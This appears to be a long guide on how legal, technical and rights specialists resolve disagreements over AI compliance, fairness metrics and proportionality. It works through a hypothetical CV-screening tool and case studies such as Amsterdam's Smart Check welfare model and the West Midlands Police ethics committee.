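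The technical team members define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand the reasons behind a system's decision. To help doctors understand a prediction, they use a heat map of the five factors that most affected it, such as a patient's vital signs over the previous hours. The AI Act's closest general requirement is "transparency", which covers technical documentation, what the system can do, and the information that the deployer, here the hospital, needs to interpret the output and use it properly. The heat map can help meet that requirement but doesn't replace the documentation. A hospital could also have complete documentation while a doctor still doesn't understand why the system expects a particular patient to leave early.

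Under either meaning, the prediction may still be wrong. Hummel and colleagues point out that even when an explanation shows how a recommendation came about, staff must still judge whether to follow it. They also warn that explanations can make people trust a system more than they should.

On the CV team, the engineer might call the tool explainable because it can list what lowered an applicant's score. The lawyer might want to know whether the vendor's documents tell the company enough to use the scores properly, and the rights specialist might ask whether a rejected applicant can find out why. The team should write these down as three separate questions. If it treats explainability as a single property, the engineer will test the technical meaning and report that the tool passed, and the other two questions will go unanswered.

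### Unclear law

Reading the whole provision settles some legal disagreements. Under the AI Act, a system with a listed high-risk use isn't classed as high risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. Some of FRA's interviewees thought that this exception covered their systems, or that a high level of human involvement kept them out of the high-risk category. But the exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour. For this reason, Hummel and colleagues concluded that their hospital system was high risk, even though doctors always make the decision. The CV tool probably profiles applicants too.

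Other questions stay open after careful reading. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts (law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers) judged whether excerpts from AI systems' technical documentation complied with the AI Act, with three experts reviewing each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where, as with kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The experts differed most over the articles on data governance and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, perhaps because these require the most technical knowledge.

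*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) found something similar. Four people sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three classes, and their overall agreement was 0.69 on a comparable scale. They agreed most about documentation duties and least about requirements that called for judgment about risks specific to AI.

A disagreement that seems to be about unclear law can also come from missing facts. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts classified two open-source systems. All five rated the hiring tool high risk, but on the segmentation tool three said high risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. Two of them commented that the documentation alone was not enough to apply the rule on biometric categorisation, which determined the classification. A team should therefore ask its lawyer which facts are missing before it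 pays for an outside opinion.

If the facts are clear but the law isn't, the team can ask a specialist lawyer or the regulator, though only a court can give a final answer. Decisions about similar systems can help too. In the experiments reported in *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), practitioners classifying systems under the AI Act used worked examples with reasons for each step more often than any other help.

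Explaining the model again won't remove a legal doubt. Neither will a compromise with the lawyer, such as having a recruiter glance at every tenth rejected application. If the law requires a person to decide each case, the other nine rejections still don't comply.

### What "70% likely to be lawful" means

A lawyer who can't give a definite answer can still make a forecast. If the CV team's lawyer says the use is 70% likely to be lawful, the lawyer is predicting what a court would decide. If the lawyer judges well, courts would find the use lawful in about 70 of 100 such cases. The figure can rise because the company changes the use, for example by having recruiters read every rejected application, or because the lawyer finds a helpful ruling. Finding the ruling makes the lawyer more confident but doesn't change whether the use is lawful.

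UK government lawyers have a standard scale for these forecasts. *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (Attorney General's Office, 2026) rates the chance that a legal challenge would succeed as low (below 30%), medium low (30–50%), medium high (50–70%) or high (above 70%). The bands have been the same since at least the UK government's *Legal Risk Guidance* (2015). The percentages measure the chance of losing, so the CV lawyer's 70% becomes 30% on this scale. A team that borrows the scale should say whether its percentages measure the chance of winning or losing.

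Lawyers must forecast the outcome as if the question had reached a court, even when it probably never will. They separately rate how likely a challenge is and how much impact it would have. If the government has no "tenable" argument, meaning one that a lawyer could properly put to a court, lawyers must advise that the action is unlawful.

The office's press release, *Attorney General publishes new guidance to support lawyers across government*, goes further and describes a decision as unlawful only where no tenable argument exists. That can't be literally true, because a court can reject a tenable argument and rule that the decision was unlawful. In the top risk band, the government's own lawyers think this is more than 70% likely. Lawyers use the test to decide when to call a decision unlawful instead of describing its legal risk.

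### Whether a breach is one more business risk

Once a legal risk has a number, managers can multiply it by other numbers. Suppose one tool has a 30% chance of being unlawful and a 15% chance of going to court, while another has a 90% chance of being unlawful and a 5% chance of going to court. The company's chance of losing a case is 4.5% for both. A manager who looks only at that figure would treat the tools alike, although the first is probably lawful and the second almost certainly isn't.

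People in and around the British government have argued about this for years. Jones, who wrote *New government, new legal risk guidance*, is a former head of the government's legal service, which introduced the first version of the guidance in 2015. The 2026 version calls it "proper and constitutional" for ministers to act on any tenable argument, and treats a low chance of a legal challenge as an important factor in their decision. Jones concludes from this that ministers could go ahead with something 90% likely to be unlawful if no court will ever consider it. Ordinary people may also be unable to afford to go to court, however strong their case.

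The previous version was stricter. Under the *Attorney General's Legal Risk Guidance* (Attorney General's Office, 2024), relying on a merely tenable argument was a last resort. It might be inappropriate where an action significantly undermined people's fundamental rights, particularly if a court was unlikely to examine the action. According to the Law Gazette, Richard Hermer, the attorney general behind that version, told MPs that ministers had been told a "respectable legal argument" existed but not what the phrase implied. In *The Policy Exchange Paper on the Attorney General's New Legal Risk Guidelines*, Peretz (2024) welcomed the instruction to ignore the chance of a challenge when judging lawfulness. Peretz observes that even fairly obviously unlawful decisions often go unchallenged, partly because the people affected don't want to damage their relationship with the government. Job applicants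 who hope to apply again may be reluctant to challenge an employer for the same reason.

There is a case for taking more legal risk. Local Government Lawyer's *Attorney General tells government lawyers to adopt “private-sector approach” to client service* reported that Suella Braverman, the attorney general in 2022, thought government lawyers advised too negatively and asked them to take a "private-sector approach". Because the law is often uncertain, an organisation that waited for certainty would do very little. Jones also accepts that some opponents have enough money to challenge almost anything. Even the 2024 version allowed ministers to rely on a tenable argument when the law was unsettled or the courts needed to clarify a principle.

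These are good reasons to act when the law is uncertain, but they don't justify relying on a low chance of getting caught. The decision owner should therefore see the lawyer's answers on lawfulness and on what the company could lose as separate answers, and nobody should multiply the figures together. The British guidance is also about ministers, so a company can't use it to show that its own decisions are proper.

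### How much is enough

Suppose the vendor adjusts the CV tool, and it now shortlists 80% of suitable applicants without career breaks and 70% of those with them. Everybody accepts the figures, and the lawyer advises that the company could probably justify the remaining gap under a proportionality test. The engineer thinks the result is good enough and the rights specialist doesn't. More testing won't settle their disagreement, because they agree about what the tool does.

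A provider of recruitment AI told FRA, "No system is unbiased. What is acceptable and how to measure it?" Hummel and colleagues had the same problem with their hospital system, which predicts how much longer a patient will stay. The AI Act sets no figure for how certain a prediction must be before doctors use it to free a bed.

Someone with authority has to choose the limit and give reasons for it, preferably before seeing the results. These choices are easy to overlook. Somebody chose the company's 90% pass mark for accuracy, and could have chosen 85% or 95%, but it appears in the engineer's report and looks like a technical standard. A team that treats the choice as a factual question can keep testing until the people who object give up. If the team treats it as a legal question, the lawyer may say that a ten-point gap is lawful, and the others may take this to mean that the gap is acceptable.

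### Evidence and values

A Delphi study is one way to find out whether more evidence would end a disagreement. Experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They rated only risks they knew about, and 214 completed all three rounds.

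The researchers declared a consensus on these ratings only when at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median itself. Consensus was much more common at the extremes. The experts reached it 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable".

Repeated rounds of rating can remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions, but they didn't always do so. For the risk to AI systems' welfare, some experts rated who was responsible for harm to the systems, while others rated who was responsible for harm to humans. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

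Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risks. They describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely about values. For example, experts differed over whether companies that supply computing power or data should be responsible for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. More evidence wouldn't settle how much responsibility a company that far from the harm should bear.

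This division is the researchers' interpretation, and the study didn't test which disagreements new evidence would change. The researchers acknowledge that their questions about responsibility combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so, and how far it contributed to the harm. The last two are largely factual, so some of the disagreement about responsibility may be factual too.

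If members of an AI team disagree about who is responsible when a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects someone, they can ask separately who is able to prevent it, whose actions led to it, and who ought to put it right. The vendor may be best able to change the tool, the tool may have learned the pattern from recruiters' past decisions, and the company may owe the applicant an answer. Evidence can help answer the first two questions, but the third requires a decision.

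### Whose question it is

Suppose the rights specialist argues that the company shouldn't count career breaks at all, and the recruitment manager replies that hiring criteria are none of the team's business. The manager is objecting to the team raising the subject and hasn't yet disagreed about career breaks. If the team debates them anyway, the manager can ignore the result. The decision owner has to settle the team's remit, either by letting it examine the criteria that the tool applies or by telling the head of recruitment to answer the specialist's objection.

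People can also use the remit to avoid work. An engineer may decide that discrimination is a legal matter and never measure the gap between groups, while the lawyer waits for the engineer to report one. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for organising compliance with the AI Act, describes a similar problem. Technical teams design tests from their understanding of the system, legal teams work from the text of the law, and the two communicate worst where they need each other.

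Questions about rights are especially likely to be ones that no one is responsible for. None of the providers or deployers that FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Their assessments mostly covered data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks, although some also looked at bias. None of the providers or deployers in the employment field mentioned the right to engage in work. One deployer had measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes or policies.

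These findings come from a small sample. Only seven of the 38 interviews were about employment, and FRA doesn't present the findings as representative. The interviews also took place before the Act's high-risk rules applied and before official guidance was available, so practice may have improved since.

Making someone responsible for a question may not be enough. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) worked inside an AI start-up to turn the AI Act's requirements into practical tasks. Staff thought some requirements matched their own priorities and their existing work already met others, but they saw the rest as administrative overhead. The paper, *Engaged AI Governance*, warns that people may deal with requirements superficially unless they understand how compliance improves the system and protects its users. If the company makes the engineer responsible for checking career breaks, it should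 also explain why the lawyer and the rights specialist need the figures, and name someone who must act on them.

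## Turning a legal standard into a test that engineers can run

An engineer who agrees to check how the CV tool treats career breaks still needs to know what to measure. EU law forbids discrimination but gives engineers no figure to test against. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the law recognises two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin or age. Employers can rarely justify it, and an engineer can often find it by checking which data the system uses. Indirect discrimination happens when a neutral-looking rule, such as marking people down for career breaks, disadvantages a protected group without justification. Finding indirect discrimination usually takes measurement, and before engineers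 can measure it, somebody has to choose the groups, the harm, the measure, the threshold and the comparison.

### Who should make the five choices

The choice of groups can change the result completely. The CV team's engineer compared suitable applicants with and without long career breaks, whose shortlisting rates were 45% and 83%. But a career break isn't a protected characteristic, so the lawyer needs to compare women with men. Suppose that half of the 200 suitable applicants were women, and that women made up 30 of the 40 people with long breaks:

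| Suitable applicants shortlisted | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a long career break | 14 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 18 of 40 |
| Without one | 58 of 70 | 74 of 90 | 132 of 160 |
| All | 72 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 150 of 200 |

The tool's penalty for long breaks is nearly 38 percentage points, but the resulting gap for women as a group is six points, because most of the women had no long break.

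The lawyer should name the groups that the law protects, but others should be able to add to the list. For example, the EU's equality directives don't cover income, and the EU's Court of Justice has not explicitly recognised discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, such as age and sexual orientation. The rights specialist may want to check such groups anyway. The engineer can then say which groups on the list the company has data about. The lawyer may then have more work, because data about ethnicity or health is sensitive. Data scientists at the City of Amsterdam had to establish a legal basis before they could use such data to test a model for bias.

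The people affected should help define the harm, because others often misjudge their views. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who didn't receive welfare benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded accurate answers. Which errors to count depends on the type of system. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) distinguishes punitive systems, which can lead to something unpleasant such as an investigation, from assistive ones, which offer something people want. The CV tool is assistive, so the test should count its false negatives rather than the false positives it would count for a punitive system.

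Engineers can explain what each measure would show, but they shouldn't choose one on their own, because the choice determines whose errors count. The handbook recommends a meeting between data scientists, decision makers and a representative sample of the people affected, with simulated results to make the options concrete. The lawyer should then tell the decision owner whether the company could defend a gap as large as the proposed threshold allows, and the decision owner should choose the measure and the threshold.

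The last choice is what to compare the results with. The lawyer has to say who is in a comparable situation, which could mean all applicants or only the suitable ones. The engineer should also measure the process that the system would replace. If recruiters treat career breaks even more harshly than the tool does, the decision owner has to decide whether an improvement on the recruiters is good enough.

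### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made all of these choices for Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on its results.

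Caseworkers had been picking out suspicious applications by hand. Investigators could then demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. They found nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and that investigators would find problems in a larger share of those cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

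The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender and nationality, though it knew other characteristics might stand in for them.

### The Participation Council's request to stop

In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age. Experts don't all agree about age. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a report from the Dutch NGO Algorithm Audit, an advisory commission convened by the NGO lists age among the criteria that organisations could use when they recheck existing benefits.

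Despite these changes, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on applicants was disproportionate.

The city went ahead after its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. It made its case for a pilot in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing cases, so fewer people would face needless investigations. An enforcement officer would check each flag, and other staff would investigate and make the final decision. Paul de Koning,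 who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

The city's case was mostly about how well the model would work. The council had asked whether the city should screen applicants this way at all, given how few of them commit fraud, and a lower error rate addresses only part of that question. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later cited the council's "valuable input" as an example of participation, without mentioning that the council had asked the city to stop.

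### Four measures of the same model

When the city tested its first model in May 2022, the results looked biased against people without Dutch nationality. How biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four:

| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone flagged, out of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
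| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. Counts of people make the reason easier to see. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530: 177 wrongly and 353 rightly. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346: 137 wrongly and 209 rightly.

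Non-Dutch applicants therefore had more flags and more wrong flags. Fewer of them did not need investigating, about 403 in every 1,000 compared with 530 for Dutch applicants, as calculated from the false positive rates. The gap in the false positive rate is especially wide because the model made more mistakes among a smaller number of people who did not need investigating. But the model also correctly flagged far more non-Dutch applicants, so wrong flags were a smaller share of all flags for this group. They made up 177 of 530 flags, or a third, compared with 137 of 346, or 40%, for Dutch applicants.

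Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were more likely than their Dutch counterparts to be investigated. But among the applicants who were investigated, a larger share of the Dutch had done nothing wrong. An official who saw only that share, called the false discovery rate, could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

The last three measures depend on the city's labels, which record staff judgments about which applications deserved investigation. The figures imply that staff labelled about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data as deserving investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. The city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. If staff were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, part of this difference is due to their bias. Only the share flagged avoids this problem, because calculating it doesn't require the labels.

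*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications and trained it on its staff's earlier choices. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

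Better engineering can't always make the four measures agree. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who don't need investigating. For Dutch applicants, that is 25.86% × 53% = 13.7%. If the proportion who don't need investigating differs between two groups, equal false positive rates produce unequal false positive shares, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone.

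A smaller example shows the effect on the other measures. Take two groups of 100 people, and suppose that 50 people in group A need investigating but only 20 in group B. A model finds 80% of the people who need investigating in each group, and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Share flagged | 45% | 24% |
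| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | 5% | 8% |
| False discovery rate | 11% (5 of 45) | 33% (8 of 24) |

An innocent person is equally likely to face investigation in either group, but a flag in group B is three times as likely to be wrong. The model could make only two wrong flags in group B if it had to lower that group's false discovery rate to 11% and still find the same 16 people. An innocent person in group A would then be four times as likely to face investigation as one in group B (10% against 2.5%).

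Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing one bias always increases another. A perfectly accurate model would correctly flag 60% of Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants and 47% of its Dutch ones, with no wrongful flags, and all four gaps would be smaller than in the first model. The trade-off arises when a model still makes errors and the engineers can only move them from one group to another.

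### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because investigating people without cause burdens them, and an equal share spreads that burden evenly across groups. The city rejected the false discovery rate, arguing that it focuses on how efficient the model's predictions are and neglects the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate. The city needs to know only how many people are in each group and which flags were wrong. The false positive rate also requires an estimate of how many unflagged people were innocent, and in normal use nobody investigates them. But an equal share of the whole group can still mean an unequal risk for innocent people. If the model wrongly flagged five people in each group of the small example, the risk would be 10% for an innocent person in group A and about 6% for one in group B.

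Other staff at the City of Amsterdam chose a different measure, the false positive rate, for a model that helps select suspected illegal holiday rentals for investigation. They also considered investigations a burden, but they were most concerned about residents whose homes did not need investigating. The reasoning was sound in both cases, so a team that records only "we tested for bias" leaves out the most important part, which is why it chose its measure.

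### Reweighting, the pilot and the decision to stop

By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

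The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the opposite among the remaining cases. This weakened the association the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants.

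It appeared to work, because Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model was more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did an existing bias against full-time parents that the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

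The city ran its pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, so the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

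Part of the failure probably came from a cut-off score that was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, because dividing 1,600 applications by group and outcome leaves fairly small numbers. Even so, the reversal shows that a correction that works on old data may not work on new applicants.

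De Koning's team wanted about another year to test and improve the model, though it could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

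The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model disadvantaged in the pilot. Nobody can say whether the model or the caseworkers were worse during the pilot, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening and there were no parallel results to compare. A team planning a similar pilot could make that comparison possible by sending a random sample of applications through the old process.

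### How large a gap the law allows

Under the four-fifths rule, a well-known US threshold, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The Amsterdam handbook equates such a result with discrimination, but in US law the threshold is a rule of thumb, and an employer can still defend the criterion that caused the gap. The handbook also advises teams to set their own threshold for each system.

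Among the suitable applicants in the CV case, women are shortlisted at 92% of the rate for men, which passes the test. People with career breaks are shortlisted at only 55% of the rate for everyone else, but they are not a protected group.

The rule can give odd results when a team applies it in another setting. Suppose a fraud model flags 6% of one group and 3% of another. People in the first group are twice as likely to face investigation. But if the engineer counts not being flagged as the good outcome, the rates are 94% and 97%, and the model passes easily.

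The data scientists who worked on the holiday rental model adapted the rule for false positive rates and accepted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. Three of the four measures for Smart Check's first model fall outside that range: the share flagged (1.53), the false positive rate (1.70) and the false positive share (1.29). The false discovery rate (0.84) falls inside it. The gap between women and men in the pilot (1.22) also falls inside, so applying the holiday rental project's range could have cleared a result that contributed to ending Smart Check.

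A newer Dutch guideline, a voluntary agreement for public bodies that the standards organisation NEN published in June 2026, uses the share flagged as a first check. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), by TNO, a research institute that helped to write the guideline, describes how it works. If 10% of the population has a migration background, a similar proportion of the people an algorithm selects should have one. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or change its approach. Smart Check's first model flagged non-Dutch applicants about one and a half times as often as Dutch ones, so it would presumably have needed a justification.

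EU courts rarely set a figure. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, collected the phrases judges use, such as "considerably more" and "far more". In one case, the Court of Justice found discrimination where women made up 80% of the people at a disadvantage. In another, an adviser to the court suggested that 60% would probably be too low. The court has also compared rates. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for dismissal. The difference did not appear considerable to the court. A smaller gap may be enough if it persists for a long time.

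The CV tool looks quite different under these two approaches. Women are 75% of the suitable applicants with long career breaks, which is close to the 80% in the first case. But the shortlisting rates of 78% and 72% are closer together than the figures in *Seymour-Smith*. A company that wanted to clear its tool would therefore choose to compare shortlisting rates.

### Whether fairness testing can be automated

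Wachter and colleagues argue that no program can decide whether a system complies with EU discrimination law. Judges choose the groups, weigh the harm and assess the evidence case by case, and lawmakers deliberately left them this freedom. Developers who wrote a fixed measure and threshold into their software would be taking over a decision that belongs to the courts. Wachter and colleagues also warn that this flexibility lets organisations choose whichever test makes them look best. People are less likely to complain about an algorithm, because they may never find out that it treated others better.

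They propose to standardise the evidence and let judges interpret it. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of the people who succeed, among people who are otherwise comparable. In the CV case, women are 28 of the 50 suitable applicants the tool rejected (56%), but 72 of the 150 it shortlisted (48%).

Even this measure requires a judgment about who is comparable. If the engineer compares only people with long career breaks, women are 73% of those rejected and 78% of those shortlisted. Among people without long breaks, the figures are 43% and 44%. The disadvantage disappears because comparing people this way assumes that a career break is a legitimate reason for rejection, which is the point in dispute.

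Weerts and colleagues agree that the law sets no target value, and that an engineer who asks for one will usually be told "it depends". But they think the case law offers more guidance than a list of inconsistent percentages suggests. On their reading, the main question is whether a rule reinforces an existing inequality. They cite a case about cuts to large pensions, which mostly affected men. An adviser to the Court of Justice attributed the imbalance largely to men's higher earnings and saw no new disadvantage. A purely statistical test might have flagged the cuts as discrimination against men. Penalising career breaks is different, because women already lose income when they take time off to care for children. Even a six-point gap might matter there. This principle helps a lawyer argue a case, though Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that critics accuse the court of applying it inconsistently.

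They also point out that a claimant may not need statistics. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that the face recognition check in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in an interim judgment that her experience, together with research on similar software, was enough to make the university prove that it had not broken the law. She could have brought her complaint even if the software had passed a company's own fairness test.

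Automated testing is still useful. A program can calculate the same measures every month and alert the team when a gap grows, and Amsterdam discovered the reversal in its pilot only because it kept measuring. TNO similarly says the Dutch guideline helps organisations but "does not act as a referee". The danger is that people treat the test as the whole decision. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, worried that the many protocols around Smart Check had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city considered justified.

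A company may first justify a gap by citing the tool's accuracy, and Weerts and colleagues think a court might accept that. But the CV tool's 92% accuracy measures only how often it agrees with the recruiters' old decisions, which is weak evidence that it finds good employees. The lawyer would also ask whether a less discriminatory method could serve the same purpose, and the engineer can't answer that by testing this tool alone.

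## When the objection is about justification, not performance

When courts apply the proportionality test to an interference with rights, one step is to decide whether a less discriminatory method would do the same job. Engineers can supply evidence for parts of the proportionality test, but they cannot complete it by testing the tool.

### The proportionality test, step by step

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of the proportionality test in their usual order. The measure must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that a less harmful measure would not be enough. Finally, its benefits must outweigh the harm to the right. UK courts apply a similar test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat* (2013). There, the aim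 must also be important enough to justify limiting a right at all, and a less harmful alternative makes the measure unnecessary only if it doesn't compromise the aim too much.

| Step | Question about the CV tool | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | What does the company want from the tool, and may it want that? | Not needed |
| Suitability | Does the tool help to achieve it? | Needed, and often decisive |
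| Necessity | Would a less harmful method work about as well? | Needed to compare the methods |
| Balance | Is the benefit worth the harm to applicants? | Needed for the size of each, but not for the comparison |

Saving recruiters' time is a legitimate aim, but no test result could make it legitimate to avoid applicants who might take parental leave. Suitability is mostly a technical matter, and the company's 92% match with old decisions is weak evidence of it.

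To test necessity, the engineer could remove the penalty for career breaks and run the tool again. If the new version finds good applicants about as well, the company can't justify the penalty, however accurate the original is. If the new version does clearly worse, somebody has to decide how much worse is acceptable. At the last step, the engineer can estimate how many hours the tool saves and how many suitable applicants lose an interview, but can't determine by measurement whether the time saved justifies the lost interviews.

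A measure must pass every step, so technical evidence alone can rule out a tool, for example by showing that it doesn't work, but it can never justify one.

### The West Midlands Police committee

West Midlands Police, an English force, has argued about all four steps, and much of the argument is public. Its Data Analytics Lab builds tools for forecasting crime and assessing offenders. In 2019 the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, set up a committee to advise on the Lab's projects, the first specialist committee of its kind in UK policing.

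Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference*, the committee's unpaid members include two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, four local residents, and representatives of the force, the commissioner, a human rights group and a crime prevention organisation. A meeting needs at least five members, including the chair, a data scientist, a human rights member and an external member.

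The committee advises by consensus, though any member can ask for a dissent to go into the minutes. It can recommend approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection, or ask for more information. The chief constable or the commissioner makes the decision. They may depart from the advice, but must then tell the committee and will ordinarily give reasons. The force gets its legal advice elsewhere, and the terms include a reminder to members that something legal isn't necessarily ethical. The committee therefore mainly judges questions of rights, although members also discuss the law and the data science.

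Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, studied how this works in practice. They interviewed 26 people: 10 from the committee, 6 from the police and the Lab, and 10 who represented local communities. They also read the minutes and examined two of the Lab's tools. Oswald chairs the committee and Paterson-Young is a member, so this was not an outside evaluation, though they published a good deal of criticism.

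They concluded that the committee broadly does its job and influences projects, but the interviewees were less united. One from the police side complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission, which an advisory committee has no power to give. A committee member hoped the advice made a difference but couldn't see whether it did. Most of the community representatives had never heard of the committee.

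### A violence prediction with an error in its code

One of the committee's best-known objections was to Most Serious Violence, a project meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. The project was part of the National Data Analytics Solution, a programme funded by the Home Office. An interviewee from the police side recalled offering the committee "a fifty four percent prediction" and being told each time that it wasn't good enough.

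The study treats the figure as a low accuracy score, but the interviewee's description sounds more like precision. If so, 46 of every 100 people the model flagged would not have committed such an offence, and police might have visited them anyway. The interviewee later saw this as a human rights issue, because "us knocking on the door" interferes with private and family life, but didn't think anyone had put it that way at the meeting.

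The project team then found an error in the code. The true figure was much lower than 54%, and the force shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections. One member remembered the committee asking for the project to be cancelled. The committee's advice of May 2020, in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), was more cautious. The committee asked the team to return with a plan and to consider whether police data could support predictions of violence at all. The team replied that it would have tried hard to avoid any coercive action based only on machine learning.

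The project failed at suitability, so nobody had to decide whether a working version would have been justified. The committee and the team had spent their time arguing about whether 54% was enough, but the number was wrong. It would have been better to start with an independent check of the code.

In the same exchange, the team said that a second model, which looked for cases of modern slavery, had a recall of 60.6% and missed 17.02% of cases. The two figures can't both be shares of the true cases, because a model with a recall of 60.6% misses 39.4% of them. The committee asked for future results as counts of people: how many in a given population the model should find, how many it would wrongly identify, and how many it would miss.

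### Searches that found nothing

The committee's longest-running case concerns a tool for offender managers, who work with people at risk of reoffending. One part of the tool calculates a harm score from how recent, frequent and severe a person's offences are, together with drug misuse and police intelligence. The other predicts whether the person will commit a high-harm crime within two years.

Members objected to the model's use of stop-and-search records in which officers had found nothing. Such a record shows that an officer suspected someone, but contains no evidence of an offence. One police interviewee pointed out that even an accurate record can be misleading, because officers stop some groups disproportionately often.

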